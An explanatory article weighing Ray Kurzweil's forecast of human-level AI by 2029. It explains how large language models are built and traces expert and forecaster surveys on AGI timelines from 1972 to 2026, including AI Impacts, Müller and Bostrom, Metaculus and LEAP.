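# Human-Level AI by 2029: The Case For and Against, and How Expert Timelines Have Moved Since 1999

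## The 1999 forecast and what "human-level" means

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, a machine that can match people across the whole range of their thinking, unlike a chess program, which matches them only at chess. Researchers have disagreed about when it might arrive since about 1956, when the field got its name. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for a reading machine for the blind and a music synthesizer, published a book predicting that computers would rival human intelligence by 2029. The public still remembers that date, though most experts who expected such machines at all put them much later. As of December 2026 the date is three years away, and some forecasters now predict earlier ones.

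Whether 2029 is plausible depends a good deal on what is supposed to happen by then, and Kurzweil has described that in more than one way.

### What Kurzweil wrote

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter each on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written as if in that year. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 (according to the chapter) or $1,000 (according to the time line at the back) would match the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. He did not expect it to pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the 2019 chapter, there are many reports of computers passing, but knowledgeable observers reject them because the judges were too naive or the interviews too short, and the consensus is that computers "have not yet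 passed a valid Turing Test". The chapter ends with an invented conversation with a woman who has just served as a judge. The computer lost, but she needed about twenty minutes to be sure, and a few of the other judges could not tell.

For 2029 he wrote that computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing Test". He added that people would still be arguing over whether machine intelligence equals the human kind "in all of its diversity". So even the original forecast had a dispute built into it. Other parts of the chapter are bolder:

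- Machines create significant new knowledge with little or no human help.
- Many of the leading artists are machines.
- Almost nobody works in production, agriculture or transportation.
- It is "difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable".
- Machines claim to be conscious, and people largely accept the claim.

Some later accounts misdate Kurzweil's forecast. *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online register of AI forecasts, lists his prediction as made for 2019, closed and incorrect. It relies on a quotation that joins two sentences with an ellipsis. The sentence about a $1,000 computer matching the brain comes from the 2019 part of his time line, but "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test" is a trimmed version of what he wrote about 2029. The entry also marks him wrong because no machines were claiming consciousness in 2019, which he had also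 forecast for 2029. Many of his other forecasts for 2019 did fail, such as virtual-reality displays in everyone's glasses, but he did not forecast human-level AI for that year.

He also predicted how AI would reach human level. In his 2029, much of the machine intelligence runs on neural networks copied from brain regions that scientists have scanned and decoded. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* in March 1999, he also predicted that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a particular person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. AI has not developed that way. The 2029 chapter comes closest to describing today's systems in a passing line about computers having read all available literature. If a language model reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and mostly wrong about the method. The date should therefore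 carry less weight as evidence, since he derived it from the falling price of computation and not from any knowledge of how the software would work.

### How he has restated it

Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but warned that because people define the Turing test differently, machines able to pass it "will not arrive on a single day", and early claims would not survive scrutiny. One such claim came in 2014, when the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to The Verge Today's *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed*, Kurzweil was among those who disputed it. By then he also had a bet on his forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

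Penguin, which published Kurzweil's sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, credits his 1999 and 2005 books with first predicting "human-level intelligence by 2029". That phrase is firmer than anything in the passages on the Turing test. The sequel repeats the date. Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus, for *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look conservative because other experts were saying two or three years. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that artificial general intelligence "will be here by 2029", according to a transcript in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*. He distinguishes this from what he calls the singularity, a merger of people with AI that multiplies human intelligence a millionfold, which he predicts for 2045.

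Kurzweil has also explained why he doesn't predict an earlier date, such as Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. On the Moonshots podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said he expected many things reminiscent of general intelligence by then, but that "we really won't be convinced in 2026". He said people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, but he still predicted 2029.

Kurzweil's date has not moved in 27 years, but his description of human-level AI has become more demanding. In an October 2024 interview, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he agreed that human-level meant matching or beating any human at anything that human can do, not just matching a typical human. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of another of his interviews, he sets the Turing test aside altogether because passing it only shows that a machine matches an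 ordinary person. His standard there is expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas across them. The 1999 line about human capabilities that machines lack hints at this standard, but a machine could satisfy the 1999 sentence about the Turing test and still fall well short of what Kurzweil now predicts for 2029.

His memory of the reasoning has changed too. While discussing the 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had calculated that a machine would need about a trillion calculations per second to do what people do, and would reach that speed in 2029. In the 1999 book, he expected an ordinary personal computer to reach that speed in 2009, and his estimate for a brain was 20,000 times higher. The 1999 text is a better guide to his original forecast than his recollections are.

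### What "human-level" can mean

The oldest meaning of "human-level" is the ability to pass as human in conversation. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, predicted that by 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. That standard is easy to meet and rewards trickery. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, for example, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, which excused many bad answers. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, had a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides conceded that entrants built their programs only to win the minor prize for best competitor. The test becomes much harder with expert judges and hours of questioning, so "passing the Turing test" means very little until someone specifies the judges and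 the time limit.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly define human-level AI by the work machines can do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, whether or not employers have bought the machines. A system that did a bookkeeper's job perfectly at ten times a bookkeeper's wage would not count. Respondents tend to put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. This gap suggests that the wording of a question can greatly affect the answer.

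Both definitions include physical work. Many people who forecast AI exclude it and ask only about work that a person could do at a computer. This is close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level or better. People use the term for different levels of ability, though, such as that of an average worker or that of the best expert in each field. A forecast of AGI is hard to use until its author specifies the level.

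Under another definition, a machine is human-level when it can learn something unfamiliar about as efficiently as a person can. On this view, the mark of human intelligence is how quickly a person learns a new skill from a little experience, and a long list of existing skills is weaker evidence of intelligence than it seems.

Suppose a company builds a system that can do any job a person can do through a laptop, as well as a good professional and for less money. It can audit accounts, write and test software, draft contracts and plan advertising campaigns. It meets the cognitive-work definition of AGI but not HLMI or FAOL, because it cannot rewire a house or lift a patient out of bed. If it needed a million worked examples to handle a new accounting package that a trainee picks up in a week, it would also fall short of human-level learning, though customers might not notice until their work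 changed.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 does not fit neatly under any of these. He predicted that jobs in farming, factories and transport would nearly disappear, which would require capable robots, or at least very good automation of physical work. His recent emphasis on expertise in thousands of fields is about thinking. The forecast could therefore fail by the first standard and succeed by the second in the same year.

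### How a large language model is built

Large language models (LLMs) have made human-level AI by 2029 a serious proposition. An LLM is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in stages.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict text. The developers feed it web pages, books and computer code, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 3.9 if that probability was 2%, and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Reliably predicting the next line of a proof is much easier with something that works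 like an understanding of the proof, and much of the disagreement about LLMs concerns how far this apparent understanding extends.

After this stage, a network only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and on people's ratings of competing answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

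The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good marks more likely. This works best on checkable tasks, where a computer can easily mark the result right or wrong, such as a sum with a known answer, a formal proof, or code that has to pass a set of tests. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to mark a business strategy or a history book. Developers can use human graders or other models for these, but they are easier to fool.

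Developers can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by using more computation when it answers a question. The model writes out its working at length before its final reply, or makes many attempts from which it or another program selects the best.

Finally, developers can run the model as an agent. Ordinary software places it in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. The loop can run for hours, and several agents can divide a job between them. The weights usually do not change while an agent runs, so what it works out in one session is lost by the next unless the software has saved notes or the developers train the model again. People who define intelligence by learning regard this as a basic defect, while others think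 good notes may be enough for most jobs.

### Reading a forecast with probabilities

Kurzweil named a year but attached no probability to it in the chapters on 2019 and 2029. Most later forecasters give a spread of years instead. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. The median forecast is 2035, which means the person thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it. They also see a 10% chance that it still won't exist in 2070. Newspapers tend to report only the median, as "expert predicts AGI in 2035".

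The same three numbers can be used to estimate the probability for 2029. It rises from 10% at the end of 2028 to 50% at the end of 2035, or just under six percentage points a year, so a straight line puts it at about 16% by the end of 2029. The true curve may not be straight, but the probability is clearly not zero. A forecaster with a median of 2035 can still take 2029 quite seriously, and the arrival of AGI that year would not by itself show that the forecaster had been foolish.

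A group's median usually means the middle member's 50% year. It doesn't show how much the members disagree. A panel with a median of 2040 may include some people who think AGI is likely by 2029 and others who doubt it will arrive this century.

"By 2029" also needs a cut-off, and the natural one is 31 December 2029. This is slightly generous to Kurzweil, whose 2029 chapter describes machines that already pass the test routinely. The cut-off matters because a year's ambiguity is a third of the three years left, though it would hardly matter in a forecast for 2060.

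People who argue about the date today broadly hold one of three positions. Some expect human-level AI by the end of 2029, because they think more computing power and AI's help in speeding up research will let current methods close the remaining gaps. Others believe language models will not lead to human-level AI, however large they become, because they lack something essential to how people learn and reason. The rest think language models will lead to it, but that the remaining work will take more than three years.

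## What experts expected from 1999 to 2015

In the March 2025 Barcelona talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that Stanford University held a conference in 2000 in response to his 1999 prediction, and that several hundred AI experts came. By his account, about 80% of them agreed that AGI would arrive but thought it would take a hundred years, and he was the only one who expected it by 2029, about seventy years sooner.

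He used to describe the poll differently. In a debate in late 2016, transcribed in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he said "we took a poll" and the consensus was hundreds of years, if ever, with 25% answering never. He gave the same figures about a year later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. By 2025 he was giving the consensus as one hundred years.

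### The Stanford conference

A conference fitting his description took place on 1 April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. According to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the background was two 1999 books, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men spoke. The lecture hall and an overflow room were full, according to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a post by csy on the technology site Slashdot.

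No independent record of a poll there has been found. An attendee's long report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), estimates the crowd at 700 to 800 and covers the speakers one by one but doesn't mention a vote. Neither do the notes by another attendee, Craig Kaplan, excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which lists every survey the research group could find on the timing of human-level AI, has no entry between 1972 and 2005.

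Someone may still have asked for a show of hands, but that would not have been a poll of AI experts, because the event was free and open to the public (announcement posted by Zero Powers, 2000, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*). The panel did not represent the field either. It included an astronomer and a magazine editor, and Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked it with people sympathetic to the idea of machine minds.

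In the partial transcript in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec, who spoke at the same event as Kurzweil, describes several generations of increasingly capable robots, ending with one that can reason. He expected this to take thirty or forty years, and remarked that the other speakers had all been talking about the same time scale. But according to Kaplan's notes, John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware, which is a direct objection to the way Kurzweil derived his date.

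Other experts of the time were also more hopeful than Kurzweil remembers. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that most of the panel at a Carnegie Mellon University conference on computers and the world of 2050 thought machines would match or surpass people within fifty years. But the magazine called the panelists "mostly true believers", so, like Hofstadter's guests, they can't represent the whole field.

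### Polls before 2009

The earliest known survey was published in 1973, long before Kurzweil's book. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the answers off Michie's graph: nobody chose five years, 1 chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts.

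The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. That forecast and all the shorter ones have proved wrong. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this median was further off than those in almost all later surveys, which were typically thirty to forty years away, even though AI researchers of that era are remembered for wild optimism. She added that the choices were coarse, so someone who thought thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

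The next surveys came more than thirty years later. In 2005 William Bainbridge surveyed 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The median date they gave for when the means would exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the brain was 2085, but few of them worked in AI.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The audience voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection. When asked how soon machines could simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of the 123 voters said in more than fifty years, 50 said never, and 23 said within fifty years.

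Kurzweil recalls the consensus at AI@50 as fifty years, but the median answer was more than fifty years, and two in five voters said never. His version makes the trend look neater, with expert estimates falling from hundreds of years to fifty and continuing to move toward his own. This error is a reason not to rely on his memory of the Stanford poll, for which there is no record to check.

The AI@50 result has problems too. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser has pointed out that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness. Another question from the same day supports his suspicion about the wording. When asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 51 of 110 voters chose fifty years or less, and only 15 said never.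 Understanding how to build something is easier than building it, but that alone hardly explains why 41% said "never" to the first question and only 14% to the second.

Bruce Klein, who then worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal survey in 2007 on when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. It drew 888 answers, the most of any survey in this period, and the median was between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts could learn little about the respondents except that they knew someone enthusiastic about AGI, so the large sample is not much more informative than a small one would be.

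The claim that experts in 2000 agreed human-level AI was a hundred years away is undocumented but not absurd. Respondents to the Bainbridge and AI@50 surveys, the two closest to 2000, predicted later dates than respondents to almost every survey that followed.

### The surveys of 2009 to 2013

From 2009, people running surveys mostly asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. At AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general intelligence, 21 attendees filled in a questionnaire of this kind on paper. Their median dates were 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test, and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, assuming an extra $100 billion in funding moved their dates by only a few years, though a typo on some forms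 gave the figure as $1 billion.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, surveyed its Winter Intelligence conference in 2011. Many of the same people attended, but the median estimate was ten years later, at 2050. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI, and got a median of 2035. His criterion was easier to meet, because the machine only had to be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also told respondents to assume favourable political and economic conditions.

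Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at FHI, ran the largest survey with a known sample, in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The later survey definition is stricter because it covers every task and counts cost. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the 100 most cited living AI researchers (TOP100). They received 170 answers from 549 invitations, counting anyone in two groups once for each.

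The table gives the median years from all these surveys, compiled by AI Impacts and by Müller and Bostrom. The 10% and 90% columns are empty where respondents gave one date without a probability.

| Survey | Who answered | Answers (response rate) | Event | 10% | 50%, or only date | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Adult human intelligence | | 2022 | |
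| Bainbridge, 2005 | Technology experts, few in AI | 26 | Functional equivalent of the brain | | 2085 | |
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference audience | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | | After 2056 | |
| Klein, 2007 | Acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast | 888 | Surpassing human-level intelligence | | 2030–2050 | |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
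| FHI, 2011 | Winter Intelligence attendees | 35 (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI and AGI researchers | 37 | Human level at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, PT-AI, 2012 | Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 (49%) | Most human professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI, 2012 | AGI conference attendees | 72 (65%) | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
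| Müller and Bostrom, EETN, 2013 | Greek AI researchers | 26 (10%) | Most human professions | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100, 2013 | Most cited AI researchers | 29 (29%) | Most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

AI Impacts' own table lists the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but those are the figures for all four groups together.

From 2009 on, every median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI falls between 2035 and 2050, roughly 25 to 40 years away. That is far sooner than a hundred years, but the samples were small and the respondents selected themselves by attending a particular conference and then choosing to answer.

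### Enthusiasts and mainstream researchers

In the Müller and Bostrom survey, the AGI group's median was 2040, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so it strongly influenced the overall median, which was also 2040. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect this group to be optimistic: people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the group's members had probably thought harder about the question than, say, specialists in machine vision.

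Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, considered TOP100 the best of these samples. He thought it was the only one that consisted of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts and used an objective rule to select people. But it included only 29 people, and they disagreed widely. Their mean date, 2072, was 22 years later than their median because a few gave very distant years. The ten-year gap between this group and the AGI group is small compared with the disagreement within each.

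The groups also differed on how AI would reach human level. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most, and let them choose as many as they liked. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and nobody in TOP100. Across all four groups, cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, and these three became the main ingredients of language models. Most respondents were therefore not picturing the technology that has since made 2029 a serious date. Their mid-century medians show what the field expected in 2013, but are weak evidence about how long the present approach will take.

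Muehlhauser suspected that many experts had been influenced by the hardware extrapolations that Kurzweil and Moravec had made famous, so the experts' medians may agree with Kurzweil's forecast partly because of that influence.

### The sceptics

Some prominent people expected human-level AI to take a century or more. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (June 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that it would take "well over 100 years", and maybe many hundreds, and that even a machine like a dog was 50 to 100 years off. But he was answering a harder question than the survey respondents were. The magazine had asked about computers as capable as the brain, and Brooks changed this to machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. Someone could agree with his timeline for conscious machines and still expect machines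 to do most jobs by 2050.

The economist Robin Hanson reached similar dates by asking about past progress. Over several years he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At those rates, going from the start to human level would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that he expected two to four centuries, or about one if people learned to emulate brains. His approach is sensible because experts know more about their field's past than its future. But the estimate assumes a constant pace. Of the six experts who commented on acceleration, only one thought progress was speeding up. Ten people is also a very small sample.

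The psychologist Gary Marcus also criticized the field's methods, but his forecast was closer to the surveys. He told the magazine that the techniques of the time were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense. Still, he thought machines might read and reason about new situations as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years, or between 2037 and 2067.

Surveys can easily miss the strongest sceptics, who may refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". To test for this bias, they pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than that group's median, but three answers are too few to show whether the survey missed sceptics. Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their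 averages. This makes little difference to the medians for the 50% date, for which only 4% of respondents answered "never", but 16.5% did so for the 90% date.

As Muehlhauser noted, surveys of AI researchers from this period do not show the field agreeing that human-level AI was a century away, even allowing for sceptics missing from the samples. Respondents also saw a real chance of it by 2029. Drawing a straight line between the median years for 10% and 50% probability puts the chance of reaching Müller and Bostrom's milestone by the end of 2029 at about 18% for the most cited researchers and 26% for the AGI group, with the other two groups in between. These figures are rough because the two medians may not come from the same people.

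## What experts expected from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 AI Impacts started a survey meant to reach AI researchers in general, whereas most earlier surveys had reached the attendees of a particular conference. It wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It repeated the survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, which makes it the best record of how the field's expectations have changed.

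### A broader sample and later dates

The first run drew 352 answers, a response rate of 21%. AI Impacts' list of surveys gives the respondents' combined forecast as a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. The respondents were a wider range of researchers than those in the surveys of 2009 to 2013, and their forecast was later. The median dates in those earlier surveys had all fallen between 2035 and 2050.

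Part of the difference is probably due to ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI. The respondents also differed, since many of the earlier answers came from enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence. The later date is therefore not evidence that anyone had become more pessimistic.

Other surveys from those years gave similar dates or later ones. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, surveyed 849 people in 2017. The AI experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, the robotics experts by 2065, and the non-experts by 2039. Kurzweil's date was much closer to the non-experts' date than to the experts' dates. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher surveyed 164 people from three AI conferences, who gave a 10% chance by 2046 and a 50% chance by 2074, the latest 50% date in AI Impacts' list. Baobao Zhang and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) heard from 296 NIPS and ICML authors, who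 gave a 50% chance by 2059, in a survey that AI Impacts lists under 2019.

ESPAI's dates come from a calculation that affects what they mean. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution), so that respondent *i* has a function *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability of HLMI by year *t*. It then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

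*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The 50% date is the year this average reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's own 50% year. A combined 10% chance by some year could mean that everybody gave it 10%, or that one person in ten was certain and the others ruled it out. The real answers fall between these extremes, with some people expecting HLMI within a few years and others expecting it to take hundreds of years.

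### The thirteen-year jump

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the previous year's two conferences, and 738 people (17%) responded. The 50% date for HLMI was 2060, just one year earlier than in the 2016 survey, even though language models had gone from a curiosity to a major line of research in the meantime.

The next survey ran in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts expanded it to authors from six leading venues and offered them $50 each, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. The respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey, taken fourteen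 months before.

The change in the sample doesn't seem to explain this shift. When Grace and colleagues looked at only the NeurIPS and ICML authors, the answers they checked were very similar to those of the whole group. The wording of the question had a large effect, but it doesn't explain the shift either. The half of respondents who named years for given probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while the half who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away, in 2057. In 2022, AI Impacts combined answers to the same two kinds of question and got 37 years, so even the half that gave the later date in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample had.

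The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts had asked about 32 of these tasks in both years, and their 50% dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, with eleven moving later. Researchers already expected most of the tasks fairly soon, which left less room for a big shift, but the pattern suggests that the general prospect of human-level AI had come to seem more real to them without a similar change in their views about particular steps.

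Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than HLMI, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. The 50% date for FAOL moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, a larger shift than for HLMI, but it was still 69 years after the HLMI date. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 survey, which puts its FAOL date after 2121. People can therefore cite the 2023 survey to show either that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or that they expect it in the next century.

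AI Impacts also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common kind of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the respondents' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do the job they knew best, that of an AI researcher, by 2033.

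People who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were less likely to respond, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. A representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier date than 2047.

### Researchers since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Going by that headline, the shift of 2023 does not appear to have reversed. Even these latest results show what researchers thought two years ago.

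One of the survey's forecasts already looks much too late. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the respondents' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, the same month the survey came out. The equivalent date in the 2023 survey was 2050, three years after the respondents' date for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can by definition solve such a problem. Different people answered the two questions, but a field with consistent views would not have put the mathematical problem later.

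People who argue against early dates often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in March 2025, 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

This result is about whether a particular method would work. Someone could doubt that bigger versions of the systems of early 2025 would be enough and still expect AGI by 2030, if they thought the missing ideas would turn up soon. The result also fits well with the ESPAI dates. If most researchers think at least one more breakthrough is necessary, and nobody knows when it will come, an even chance of AGI by the 2040s is a natural forecast.

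It is also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach. Since the survey, developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning and into running many agents together, and respondents might disagree about whether that is a new approach. The 76% is good evidence that in early 2025 the field didn't believe scaling alone would be enough. It is much weaker evidence of how those researchers would judge the systems of late 2026, or of whether developers can find what is missing by 2029.

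### Forecasters and mixed panels

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, moved much further than researchers' forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2020 the site's median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it had fallen to 2031. In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

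The Metaculus question defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one way, because a system that could do any job through a laptop might fail for lack of a capable robot body. It also considers the definition too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to manage long projects or do original science. So 2033 isn't quite a forecast of when machines will replace office workers, and it isn't clear whether that forecast should be earlier or later.

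Superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments (usually on political and economic events), started out far more doubtful. In a 2022 tournament called XPT, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using nearly the same definition as Metaculus. A year later Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but the groups also differed in how closely they had followed AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to ChatGPT.

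The most careful recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what the human would cost. Panelists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when.

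The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century, so to get the overall chance one has to multiply by 80%:

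- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance passes 50% at roughly 2057. This date combines medians that may belong to different people, but it suggests these experts were more cautious than the headline figure implies. They were also more cautious than the published researchers of 2023 had been about HLMI. One would expect earlier dates from LEAP's experts, because they had three more years of progress to look at and an easier definition, which leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person.

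The panel has raised its estimate of AI's impact, though. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months in which AI improved a great deal. Metaculus users had meanwhile been moving their dates for AGI later, so forecasters didn't agree on the direction of change.

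People who chose to enter a contest to forecast AI's progress during 2025 expected human-level AI much sooner. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In an admittedly oversimplified description, Epoch AI calls the forecasters junior AI professionals, and it thinks their views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. Their forecasts represent one well-informed community rather than the whole field.

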